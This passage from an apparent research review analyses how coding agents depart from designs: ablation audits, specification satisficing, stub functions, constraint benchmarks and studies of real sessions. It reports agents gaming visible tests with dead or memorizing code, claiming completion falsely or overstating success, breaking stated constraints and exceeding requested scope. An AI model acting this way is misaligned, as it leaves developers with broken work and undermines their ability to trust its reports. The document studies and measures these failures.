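The first report may be the hardest to catch because its statement about the services is literally true, and a reader who searched the code for them would find them. Similarly, if the agent had written the `store` module in the invented tool library but never called it, someone who checked only that the module exists would conclude that the code follows the design. The check has to confirm that the program uses the module.

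These reports come from one task, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents make false claims in ordinary use. Real developer sessions are better evidence for that. Ma and colleagues tested two models in one harness, with three runs per condition, and argue only that the failure can occur when the tests are fair and the instructions are explicit.

### Disabling the library and rerunning the tests

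Ma and colleagues checked the audit with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what depends on it. The procedure is short:

1. Find the library method that does the work, such as the one that sets a column's width.
2. Replace its body with code that does nothing, leaving its name and inputs unchanged so that the program still compiles.
3. Rerun the tests for that feature against the agent's own demo.

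Without the warning, Claude and GPT each had a run that scored 222 overall and passed all 29 resizing tests. In the Claude run, disabling the library's method for setting widths made 12 of the 29 tests fail. In the GPT run, all 29 still passed with the equivalent methods disabled, because the demo page had its own resizing code and never ran the library's version.

Disabling the 12 dead parts did not change the result of any test. As controls, Ma and colleagues disabled three parts that the audit had found in use, and the score fell each time, from 29 to 17, from 34 to 19 and from 34 to 27. The eight absent parts could not be disabled, so the finding that they were absent depends on the audit alone.

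The technique is older than coding agents. In *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, Niedermayr and colleagues (2016) emptied methods one at a time to see whether a project's tests would fail. A method is called pseudo-tested if tests run it but none fails when its body is removed. In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) repeated this on 28,808 methods from 21 Java projects. About 9% were pseudo-tested, ranging from 1% to 46% across projects.

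So a score can stay unchanged either because the program doesn't use the method or because the tests don't check what the method does. Ma and colleagues could rule out the second cause only because their audit had already shown that the demo never called the dead code. A drop in the score shows that the tested program depends on the method.

The check is weaker when the agent writes the tests. In one example, *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test writing, replaced the body of a mail-handling function with `return 0`. GPT-5.4 had tested a case where the correct result was 0, so its test still passed. Emptying every method in a project would also turn up many harmless cases. Vera-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods with the projects' developers, who thought only 30 deserved more testing. Disabling only the components named in the design seems more practical.

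The ablation also can't show whether dead code works. A dead sorting service might still work correctly for a team that imported it. Ma and colleagues could have checked by writing a demo that uses the service, as they did for the runs without tests, but each of those demos took between 1,240 and 3,392 lines of code.

### Settling for a weaker reading of a requirement

An agent can also depart from a requirement before it writes any code. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) studies cases in which an agent thinks of an approach that would meet a requirement, then settles on one that doesn't. Wang and Zhang call this specification satisficing, after the economist Herbert Simon's word for taking an option that is good enough.

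Let D be the task description, r a requirement in it, and B the agent's premises when it commits to an approach. B contains what the agent took from D plus any conclusions it has added. Specification satisficing occurs when three conditions hold:

1. The agent considers a choice a⁺ that meets r under D.
2. The agent commits to a different choice a° that it has also considered and that does not meet r under D.
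3. The agent accepts a°, meaning that a° does meet r under B.

The second and third conditions can both be true only if B contains something that doesn't follow from D. Wang and Zhang call this the agent's reason. The definition therefore doesn't require the agent to believe that it is breaking a requirement, because the agent may have adopted an interpretation under which it isn't.

Their main example comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. The task is to add a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects. If some fields can't be converted, the feature should keep the converted fields and record the failed ones. A method called `refine` then takes new data and must fix the failed fields "while preserving structured fields", meaning those already converted.

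Suppose field *a* converted correctly, fields *b* and *c* failed, and the new data has values for *a* and *b*. The agent, running DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered applying new data only to the failed fields, which would leave *a* alone, as required. But its planned version would have lost *c*'s original error message, which the agent was trying to keep although the task didn't ask for this. It then considered merging all the original input with the new data, which keeps the error message but lets the new value overwrite *a*. It wrote that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and took "preserving" to mean that the fields would still be there. The code failed two of 69 tests, so the whole task counted as failed.

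The two were compatible. When Wang and Zhang made the agent reconsider, it kept the original input, applied new data only to the failed fields and passed all 69 tests.

To see how often this happens, the researchers asked agents to report such choices on all 113 tasks and sorted the reports by the reason given.

| Reason | What the agent concludes | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
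| Intended reinterpretation | The requirement can mean something else | 36 | 77 |
| Narrowed scope | Some of the cases it covers won't arise | 22 | 95 |
| Lowered standard | A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| Perceived conflict | It clashes with another requirement | 13 | 23 |
| Total | | 90 | 227 |

GPT-5.6-Luna reported at least one such choice in 61 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. These counts probably overstate how often agents end up breaking a requirement, because they include cases where the agent was still undecided. Two other AI agents labeled the reports, and an author checked only the labels they disagreed on. Nobody compared the reports with the finished code.

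Reports of satisficing also don't indicate which tasks agents will fail. When left alone, the GPT-5.6-Luna agent solved 47.1% of the tasks in which it reported satisficing and 40.9% of the rest. If satisficing caused a large share of its failures, the agent should have solved a smaller percentage of the tasks with reports, unless the tasks without reports happened to be harder.

### Getting the agent to reconsider

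Wang and Zhang's remedy, SATISFIX, interrupts the agent once, just before it starts to write code. A message that claims to come from the task's maintainers says they may revise the task description. It asks where the agent concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, what it chose and why. An agent that has accepted a choice doesn't see it as a mistake to report, but it can still advise someone on where the wording might change. The next message withdraws the pretense, apologizes and says the task is unchanged. The agent must then list alternatives to each choice, check them against the task description and decide again.

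SATISFIX raised the share of DeepSWE tasks solved, averaged over four runs, from 44.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.6-Luna, from 53.3% to 57.1% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 42.3% to 47.8% for Qwen3.8-27B. Self-Refine, an established method in which the model criticizes and revises its own output, raised GPT-5.6-Luna's share to only 46.2% and cost more than twice as much.

The pretend role seems to matter most. When Wang and Zhang asked the same question directly, GPT-5.6-Luna solved 43.4% of tasks, the same as in the comparable run with no intervention. It solved 47.8% with the role but without the reconsideration step, and 49.6% with both. Each of these figures comes from one run, and the full gain is seven tasks out of 113. The unmodified agent's score had a standard deviation of about three percentage points between runs, so the ranking of the parts is less certain than the benefit of the full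 method.

SATISFIX didn't help more when the agent reported more choices. On the 36 tasks in which DeepSeek V4 Flash reconsidered three or more choices, SATISFIX solved 44.4% and the unmodified agent solved 54.2%. Wang and Zhang suggest that a plan built on many doubtful choices is hard to repair all at once.

### Planned functions left empty

Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, compared plans with code more directly, though only for very small models. In one call, a model read a section of a requirements document and listed up to five functions to write, with the purpose of each. The same model then wrote the functions one at a time, explaining its reasoning before each one. Four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, produced 5,145 C++ functions this way.

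Stubs made up 27.8% of the functions with an ordinary prompt and 28.5% with a prompt asking for secure code. A stub is a function that is empty, only prints or returns something trivial, or contains a placeholder comment. The automatic classifier overcounts stubs somewhat. In a sample of 100 functions, it flagged 60, while two human annotators flagged 43 and 57.

The written reasoning often did not match the code. With the security prompt, about half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned some check, such as validating an input, contained no check that a keyword search could recognize. In one case, the model explained how it would parse a web page and scan it for harmful content, but the code it wrote consisted of comments and `return true`.

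Larger models may rarely leave functions empty, so these rates don't apply to the agents in Ma and colleagues' study. A safer conclusion is that a function's name and a convincing explanation above it are poor evidence that the function does anything.

### The check, a compromise, or inability

These results have at least three possible explanations. An agent may consider the work done once it passes the available check, it may understand a requirement but settle for less, or it may be unable to do the whole job.

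Ma and colleagues' experiment supports the first explanation best. The task stayed the same, only the tests and accompanying instructions changed, and the dead parts appeared when agents ran the tests. But the tests also required a demo with particular pages, which gave the agent a convenient place to put the behavior. No condition required the demo but withheld the tests, so the experiment can't fully separate the two influences.

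The GPT agent wrote all four parts of the library when it had no tests, so a simple lack of ability doesn't explain the results. But it never both fully used the library and got a near-perfect score in the same run, so doing both may have been too hard for it. Claude did both in four runs.

It is harder to tell whether the agents knew they were neglecting the library. In one GPT run, the agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which sounds deliberate, and its library lacked three parts. But in a Claude run, the agent set out to find "the minimum implementation needed" and still kept all four parts in use. Ma and colleagues think such remarks suggest that the agents knew, while the final reports suggest that they didn't notice the gap. The researchers could read only summaries and stated intentions, because the providers encrypt the full reasoning.

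Wang and Zhang rely even more heavily on written reasoning, since their definition depends on what an agent considered and accepted. Mahmud and colleagues' results give a reason not to treat that reasoning as a record of how the agent produced the code. SATISFIX provides some evidence that doesn't rely on it. The same model solved more tasks after reconsidering, so it had been able to solve them. This shows that its earlier failures on those tasks came from poor choices rather than inability, but it can't show that the agent knew the choices were poor.

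Ability clearly matters in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests for single features and withheld tests that combine those features. Nearly all agents did well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the withheld ones. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores reward hacking, and one agent built a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorized the test inputs. But an honest attempt whose parts don't work together would produce the same kind of gap, and the scores don't distinguish the two without runs in which the visible tests are missing.

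Sion and April found no such gap, and their builder passed the hidden tests in every run. Those tests checked behavior, however, so they could also have missed a dead component.

The models in Mahmud and colleagues' study had no tests, so they can't have written the stubs to pass one. Inability doesn't fully explain the stubs either, because the models could have written some of those functions the first time. The three models that could use feedback had two rounds to repair compiler errors and retry functions that were missing or empty. After those rounds, their share of stubs and missing functions with the ordinary prompt fell from 28.1% to 16.5%.

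## Benchmarks that score design rules separately from tests

Ma and colleagues audited 18 builds of a single component, while several benchmarks from 2026 cover hundreds of tasks. These benchmarks grade each patch separately on whether the software behaves correctly and whether the code follows the project's design constraints. Design constraints are rules about how code must be written or structured, beyond the behavior asked for.

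### Two grades for one patch

Each grade has two outcomes, so every patch falls into one of four groups. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted agents' patches this way in a benchmark called SWE-Shield. The table shows the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches for SWE-bench Pro issues that fell into each group.

| | Passes the tests | Fails the tests |
|---|---|---|
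| Satisfies the design constraints | 22.5% | 27.7% |
| Does not satisfy them | 20.2% | 29.6% |

A benchmark that only runs tests would count every patch in the left-hand column (42.7%) as a success, although nearly half of them don't satisfy the constraints. The invented tool library belongs in the bottom-left cell because it passes its tests but is missing the `store` module.

The constraints in SWE-Shield come from developers' review comments on earlier changes to the same project. A language model extracts the reviewers' suggestions, checks whether the final code adopted them, and merges related suggestions into a constraint with conditions for when it applies. Yu and colleagues leave out plain bug descriptions and simple style rules. Human annotators then checked which constraints were relevant to which issues, leaving 1,787 constraints for 495 issues in six projects. One constraint,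 from the web framework Django, requires a file-locking function to catch only `BlockingIOError`. An agent's patch caught every operating-system error instead, which could hide unrelated failures.

Three language models review each patch, and each labels every constraint satisfied, violated or not applicable. A label of "satisfied" or "violated" counts only if at least two models agree on it. A patch satisfies its constraints only if at least one applies and it violates none of those that do.

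Across seven agents, 47% to 65% of the patches that passed the tests fell in the bottom row. That range overstates violations, because the bottom row also includes patches to which no constraint applied. Yu and colleagues don't report how many of those patches passed the tests, but their totals give a minimum violation rate. For the three agents tested on issues from SWE-bench Verified, that minimum is 27% to 29% of passing patches, assuming every patch without an applicable constraint passed.

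The two grades were almost unrelated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied the constraints in 53% of its passing patches and 48% of its failing ones. Yu and colleagues measured the relationship with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 when the grades are unrelated to 1 when one perfectly predicts the other. V was at most 0.12 for any agent, and none of the seven results was statistically significant.

This is good evidence that tests are a poor substitute for checking the design, but weaker evidence that the two grades are independent. The paper says the calculation excludes patches to which no constraint applied, but the published values match a calculation that counts those patches as not satisfying the constraints. Random grading errors also push V toward zero, and human experts agreed with the AI reviewers on only 80.8% of a sample.

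### Working repairs that break a stated rule

An agent might also score badly on design because the constraint can't be combined with a working fix. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Gate*, rule this out by supplying two reference repairs with each of their 303 tasks. They take a requirement from a real code review, find another Python project where it makes sense, and insert a bug there. Each task has one test for the behavior and another for the constraint, and the code must produce these results before the task enters the benchmark:

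| Version of the code | Behavior test | Constraint test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Passes | Not required |
| With the bug | Fails | Not required |
| With a repair that breaks the rule | Passes | Fails |
| With a repair that follows the rule | Passes | Passes |

In one task, a function that exports data tables silently accepts a data type it can't handle. The fix requested in the issue is an explicit error, and the constraint is that the error message must name the unsupported type. A repair that raises an error without the name passes the behavior test but fails the constraint test. The last two rows of the table show that a repair can work and still break the constraint, and that a repair can pass both tests.

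He and colleagues ran four models on these tasks. The models produced 644 repairs that passed the behavior tests, but 221 of them (34%) broke the constraint, even though the prompt stated it. For GPT-5.5, the best of the four, the share was 29.5%.

Agents do break some constraints because they don't know about them, though. When He and colleagues left the constraint out of the prompt, about half of the working repairs broke it. Including the constraint raised the share of tasks in which GPT-5.5 satisfied both tests from 41.3% to 52.8%. It also seemed to make the repair harder. GPT-5.4 mini fixed the bug in 71.6% of tasks without the constraint and 61.7% with it. These figures come from one run per task, but Yu and colleagues found a similar trade-off. When they gave agents the relevant constraints and asked them to revise their patches, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches with a violation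 fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, while pass rates fell for every model except GPT-5.

SWE-Gate includes only tasks in which at least one plausible repair would break the rule, so the 34% figure does not estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary work. The benchmark also covers only rules that a test can check by running the code. About half of its tasks concern how errors are raised or reported. It could include a rule like "all database access goes through `store`" only if breaking the rule changed something observable.

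A benchmark has to inspect the code to check structural rules. For *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 small C++ tasks, each with hidden tests and a script that looks for signs of a particular structural fault. They tried 23 combinations of model and setup, and 64 of the 483 results passed every test but failed the structural check. That is about 27% of the results that passed the tests. Unlike He and colleagues, they didn't tell the agents which structure they wanted. Agents did worst on tasks about limiting dependencies between parts of a program, where they passed both the tests and the structural check 4.3% of the time.

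### Why so few tasks pass every item

A real design contains many commitments, and a builder has to satisfy all of them at once. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 358 tasks averaging about eight separate requirements each, such as leaving a public interface unchanged or reproducing a bug before fixing it. Other checklist items relate several requirements to each other. Fixed rules grade some items and an AI reviewer grades the rest, using both the code and the agent's trajectory.

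Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline harness did best of the 19 combinations of model and harness. It met 70.1% of the individual requirements and 63.7% of the items that relate requirements to each other, but it passed every item on the checklist in only 19.0% of tasks.

Most of that drop is arithmetic, because more items mean more chances to fail, as with longer plans. If an agent meets each of *n* independent items with probability *p*, it meets them all with probability *pⁿ*. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 69.0% of all items, and the average checklist has 9.6, so the formula predicts an all-items score of about 3% (0.69^9.6). The actual score is higher because failures cluster in certain tasks and some checklists are short. Even an agent that met 95% of items would pass only about 60% of ten-item checklists under the same assumptions. An all-items score is therefore the right measure of whether an agent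 built the whole design, but a low score doesn't mean that the agent ignored most of it.

The relating items come in three kinds:

- AND: the agent must meet all of the requirements.
- THEN: it must meet them in a given order.
- PRIORITY: two requirements pull against each other, and the agent must uphold the more important one.

On average, agents passed 58.1% of the AND items, 46.7% of the THEN items and 64.0% of the PRIORITY items. These scores are also low partly because of arithmetic, since an AND item fails if any of its parts fails. The low THEN score suggests that agents also have trouble with order, which fits the evidence from agent logs. However, the AI reviewer agreed with people less on ordering and priority items than on others.

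The 81% also includes failures that have little to do with design. Of the 2,836 single requirements, 62 concern the language of the agent's answer and 66 concern its tone, such as a ban on emojis. Averaged over 14 of the combinations, compliance was lowest for reporting, at 41.0%, and was about 64% to 67% for code style, implementation and the permitted scope of changes. Agents departed more often from instructions about how to work and what to report than from instructions about the code.

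Among the 19 combinations, the ones that completed more tasks also tended to pass more checklist items, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This is consistent with SWE-Shield, because a stronger agent is likely to do better on both grades, even though passing a test may still be weak evidence that a particular patch follows the design.

### Prose, diagrams or code as the design

Perhaps agents would follow a design better if they received it in another form. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, tested this with a design for a small task-management service. Its services for users, tasks, comments and so on must never call each other directly, and instead exchange messages through a shared event bus. Canedo wrote the design in five forms:

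1. plain prose;
2. diagrams with a numbered list of rules;
3. the diagrams and rules plus OpenAPI, a formal description of the web interface;
4. C4, a notation for software architecture;
5. TypeScript interfaces, code that declares what each part must provide without implementing it.

Each of six models built the service three times from each form, for 90 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the results from 1 to 10. Canedo also recorded whether each model ran the demo program it had written to try out the finished service.

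| Model | Average score | Gap between best and worst form | Runs in which it ran its own demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.42 | 0.17 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.55 | 1.67 | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 7.08 | 0.92 | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.68 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.07 | 2.42 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.35 | 1.08 | 0% |

Canedo concludes that the form matters a lot for weaker models but hardly at all for strong ones. This is plausible but not established, because there were only three runs per form and no significance tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores differed by as much as 2.25 points between runs that used the same form, and the gap between forms was slightly smaller for GPT-5 mini than for the stronger GPT-5.

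The most striking claim is that Gemini 2.5 Flash implemented 33% of the required web routes when it worked from prose and 100% when it worked from TypeScript interfaces. The model's figures for the five forms are all 33%, 67% or 100%. This would make sense if the checker found either every route or none in each of three runs, in which case the improvement is two more successful runs. It is still reasonable to expect interfaces to help, because the agent can copy them into the program and the compiler can then check part of the design.

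Canedo's comparison with runs that had no design is more convincing, though less surprising. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built the service three times from a list of features and routes. It implemented every route each time and never built an event bus. It scored 5.08 on average, compared with 8.42 when it had the prose design. The list specified the required behavior but not the structure, and the agent chose a simpler structure.

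Gemini 2.5 Flash never ran its own demo in 15 attempts, so any claim it made that the service worked was not based on a demo run. The models tested are old by late-2026 standards, and current ones may check more often. However, running the program would not have exposed a missing event bus.

### Taste, misgrading and conflicting rules

Some of the rules are debatable. In one *Needle in the Repo* task, an agent has to extend a function called `add` to four types of number. In 17 of the 23 setups, the agent wrote a separate one-line version for each type, which passed the tests. The structural check rejects this and requires a single generic version, because each new type would otherwise need another copy. With so few types, many programmers would accept either approach, and the task didn't ask for a generic version.

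Other rules are arbitrary but still binding. Truong, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, point out that Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask, another web framework, prohibits one. They used only the mandatory rules in projects' own documentation, 823 in all, and found that agents violated 43.1% of those that applied. Most of these rules concern documentation, language style and tests, so the result is little evidence of how well agents follow architectural rules.

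Scoring patches against unwritten rules is harder to justify. Yu and colleagues found that some developer-approved patches also violated the constraints mined from code reviews. Either the maintainers missed the problem or they didn't consider the rule binding in that case. Without knowing how often human patches fail the same check, we can't say how many of the agents' violations a maintainer would reject.

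AI reviewers' mistakes can't explain the whole gap between the two grades, because SWE-Gate, *Needle in the Repo* and the benchmark by Truong and colleagues use only executable checks and also find a gap. But executable checks are sometimes wrong too. Canedo's automated checker gave an average of 96.8% for compliance with the architecture to the three programs that lacked an event bus, the architecture's central component. It also gave 100% to the programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro built from TypeScript interfaces, although the AI reviewer gave those programs an average of 4.50, the lowest in the study. Either the checker or the reviewer graded those programs badly wrong, or they measure different things.

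Conflicts between rules are a bigger problem for long checklists. In SWE-Gate, the compliant repair proves that the agent could have both followed the rule and fixed the bug. ANCHOR has no such proof for its full checklists. Five engineers audited the individual requirements in 50 tasks and judged 94% of the requirements feasible. If the remaining 6% were spread evenly, about four tasks in ten would contain at least one requirement that was impossible or got in the way of the work. The scoring also penalizes agents that handle PRIORITY items correctly. An agent that sacrifices the less important requirement passes the PRIORITY item but fails the sacrificed requirement and therefore the whole checklist.

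Canedo's design contains a conflict that may only appear once building starts. When someone comments on a task, the service must notify the person assigned to it. The comment service has no record of who that is, and the design forbids it from querying the task service. Some agents passed the information through another component, while others working from prose improvised workarounds or silently broke the rule. The better response would have been to raise the problem and record a change to the design.

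An agent that writes its own design may run into the same kind of conflict, without anyone else having checked the design. Otherwise, these benchmarks give only indirect evidence about such agents, because the rules come from the project or the experimenter. An agent might follow its own rules more closely, since it chose them and has already put them into words. It might also write vaguer rules that are easier to satisfy. The closest comparison is SWE-Gate with the constraint in the prompt, where the agent knows the rule and a compliant repair exists. Even there, the benchmark grades only the code, so a departure the agent explained in its work report counts the same as one it concealed.

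## What real sessions and repositories show

Records of ordinary work give a better idea than benchmarks of how often agents depart from a design, and they also show what the people involved noticed. But they rarely include a correct answer to compare with, so researchers have to rely on developers' complaints, the agent's logs or the project's written rules.

### What developers objected to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Most were chat histories that developers had exported with a tool called SpecStory and published with their code. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. About 60% of the sessions took place in a code editor and the rest on the command line.

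Tang and colleagues counted a misalignment only if the developer corrected the agent or objected in the chat. GPT-5.4 read each session and described every such episode, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it checked whether the quotations supported the description, and it rejected 46% of the 29,896 episodes. The most common reason for rejection was a claim that the agent hadn't done something, when the log simply didn't show the agent's tool calls. Two experts then reviewed a sample of 200 remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

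The model also sorted the 16,118 remaining episodes by type. An episode can have more than one type, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Tang and colleagues didn't classify episodes by their relation to a design, so the last column is an interpretation.

| What the agent did | All | Editor | Command line | Relation to a design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% | Departure from a stated rule |
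| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% | Usually a wrong design |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% | False report, which may hide a departure |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% | Usually an ordinary bug |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% | None directly |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% | Departure from the agreed scope |
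| Used a tool or command wrongly | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% | None directly |

Broken constraints and work beyond the request are the two types that depart from something agreed. Some of these episodes closely resemble drift. One developer wanted a minimal database change to let one column be empty, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Other agents added infrastructure or changed the architecture when the developer had asked for something narrow.

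But many broken constraints have nothing to do with a design. For example, agents asked for confirmation after a developer told them not to, or marked tasks as done before the developer approved them. The 38.3% is also a share of complaints, not of sessions or work done, so it doesn't measure how often agents drift.

In most of Tang and colleagues' examples of false reports, the agent announces that a feature, an upload or a deployment works, and the developer's next message reports that it doesn't. They don't count how often developers discovered problems this way. In one session, a developer asked an agent to verify a task again, item by item, and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that it had reviewed everything and that 10 of 10 tasks were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got a database error because the column `extra_ips` didn't exist.

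That developer had asked for much the same check that the agent skipped in the invented tool library, but got a false answer. The developer found the missing column only because using the feature produced an error. Using the tool library would not reveal its missing `store` module, so these logs probably underrepresent structural departures. They also omit problems that developers noticed and fixed without comment.

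The chat shows a resolution for only 9.3% of the episodes. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3.0% it corrected itself. These figures don't measure how often agents catch their own mistakes, because the data leave out any mistake an agent fixes before the developer notices it and objects.

In nine out of ten episodes, the only effects on the developer were extra effort and reduced trust, and 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. These figures are reassuring about destructive accidents but less so about drift, because its cost may not appear until someone has to change the code later.

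### Changes between early 2025 and spring 2026

From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell. Broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of episodes, while the share involving faulty code, misdiagnosis and unrequested work shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward writing correct code and finishing confidently more than obeying constraints and reporting honestly, which are harder to measure.

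The total was falling, so the growing shares don't mean agents broke more constraints than before. Part of the change comes from a shift toward the command line, where developers complain more often about both broken constraints and false reports. When Tang and colleagues analyzed the two settings separately, the share of broken constraints grew significantly in each, but the growth in the share of false reports was not significant in either. The evidence that false reporting became a larger part of the problem is therefore weak.

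The overall decline may partly reflect the same shift. Command-line sessions had 0.051 episodes per developer message, compared with 0.132 in editors. People who delegate larger tasks from the command line may also look at less of the code between messages, and so complain less even if the agent departs from the design just as often.

### False and unsupported claims in work reports

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied what agents tell developers about their own work. They call a claim unfaithful if it is false or goes beyond what the agent's records support. For example, one agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real application and assured the user that it would start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt, but the claim would have been unfaithful even if the plugin had worked.

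To see what such claims look like, Yang and colleagues started with the false reports that Tang and colleagues had found in SWE-chat. They kept cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was false or corrected it. This left 339 claims they could classify, a few of which belong to two categories.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent says that all changes are in place, but the page has other controls that it didn't change |
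| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reports 14 pending to-do items, but there are 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent states the cause of silent audio as a fact, although no test has isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent says that a fix is in a set of changes that the project had merged before the fix existed |

In nearly half of the overstatements, the agent claimed the work was complete when a required part was missing. In others, the work failed under a condition the agent had promised to handle, or the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole feature worked.

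In one of these cases, a database needed the same indexes on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. The agent's two index tests passed and it reported "All tasks complete," but the code stopped before creating the indexes on tables that already had a certain kind of key. In another case, the agent listed seven places where it had added a tooltip, but at one of them it had imported the tooltip component and never displayed it. One agent in the Angular experiment similarly listed services that were unused.

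These agents had usually done real work. One merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository. A reader who checked the test results would have found them correct and might then have trusted the rest of the report.

Yang and colleagues also measured what happened after users challenged the claims. Dealing with a problem took a median of 3 more user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. A few long cases raise the averages to 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes. The recorded time leaves out the gaps before the user's next message, so it misses most of the time people spent reading, testing and deciding how to respond. It includes the agent's work to finish or repair the software, much of which would have been necessary even if an honest report had avoided the dispute.

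Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% in other sessions. The false claims may not be the only reason, because users are also annoyed when software doesn't work.

### How often reports contain such claims

Yang and colleagues selected only wrong claims for that first sample, so it can't show how often reports contain unfaithful claims. To measure that, they drew a separate random sample of SWE-chat sessions and took one report from each. After they excluded reports outside the study's scope, 435 remained. One researcher compared each report with the log of the work that preceded it, and another verified the judgments. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those 162 reports contained more than one.

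Reports in this sample make about six checkable claims on average, so even a fairly reliable agent has several chances to get one wrong. The published scores of FaithDetector, an automated checker that Yang and colleagues tested on these annotations, imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful.

Multiplying the 69.3% and 37.24% figures would not give a valid estimate of how many reports overstate success, because the first covers only mistakes that users catch and agents admit, while the second doesn't depend on anyone having complained. Users can easily discover that a feature doesn't work, but they may not notice a mistaken explanation of why it failed. Overstated success is therefore probably more common among challenged claims than among unfaithful claims in general.

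Yang and colleagues present the 37.24% as a result for the reports they sampled, not an estimate for the whole collection. Some claims could not be settled from the logs, so the true share in the sample may be higher. The figure may not apply to other agents, since Anthropic's Claude models produced 94.9% of the SWE-chat responses that Tang and colleagues annotated. The sessions came from developers who chose to share them and include no private company projects.

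A narrower definition gives lower numbers. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, counted only claims of completion that the agent's own records contradict. It found such claims in 6 of 42 final reports on building a new agent and in 3 of 19 on improving one. The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure, so an admission of failure may be more trustworthy than a claim of success, although there were few reports.

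A false report can hide drift from someone who would otherwise have objected, though it isn't drift itself. The agent that counted 14 to-do items, for example, had created the right files and only got the total wrong. In 27.6% of the false-report episodes that Tang and colleagues found, the agent had also broken a constraint, often while reporting that it had met the developer's condition. These episodes, about 1,000 or 6% of the total, are the closest real counterpart to the claim in the tool library example that all five design decisions were in place.

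### Descriptions that the next agent reads

A departure can also leave a description that misleads the next agent. Many such descriptions are in context files, which are instruction files for agents, such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`. Ghimire and Damian checked two kinds of statement in the context files of 3,346 open-source projects.

The first kind names a folder or file. A program extracted 41,090 of these path claims from inline text and folder diagrams, then looked for each path in the project and couldn't find 5.3% of them. Many of the missing paths were placeholders or examples rather than claims about the project. In a hand-checked sample of 180 missing paths from context files, 42% were real errors, which gives an estimated error rate of 2.2% for all path claims. The rate for README files, which people write mainly for other people, was 3.5%.

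This check only confirms that a path exists. If a context file says `src/server/db/` contains all database access, the claim passes when the folder exists, even if every page queries the database directly. The low error rate is good evidence that agents can find their way around a project, but not that the description of its structure is right.

The second kind of statement is an import rule. A keyword search found 1,645 candidate sentences. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the ones that stated a rule and translated each rule into a form that a program could test against the code's import statements. Ghimire reviewed each translation. About half of the sentences that stated a rule couldn't be tested, often because the parts they named didn't correspond to folders.

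At least 33 of these 184 rules were broken from the start, and nearly all of those stayed broken. The true number is probably higher, because Ghimire checked by hand 40 of the rules that the program had passed and found that it had missed violations of 5. One project's context file prohibits importing Go's standard JSON package in business code, but that code already imports it in 107 places. An agent that reads both has to guess whether to follow the rule or the existing code. Ghimire and Damian leave the question of what agents do in that situation to future experiments, and recommend that developers mark such rules as goals.

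Over a median of 1.7 months, 2.6% of the path claims that were correct when written became stale because the code changed. Developers or agents fixed 61% of these, usually in the same commit that changed the code, while the rest tended to stay wrong. But slightly more than half of the real errors were claims that had never been true. Some named folders from a planned layout that nobody built, like the `store` module in the tool library's design.

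Ghimire and Damian also examined 7,480 later commits that changed code covered by a rule. Only 14 added a confirmed violation: 5 of the 1,728 commits with visible signs of an agent (0.29%) and 9 of the others (0.16%). With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

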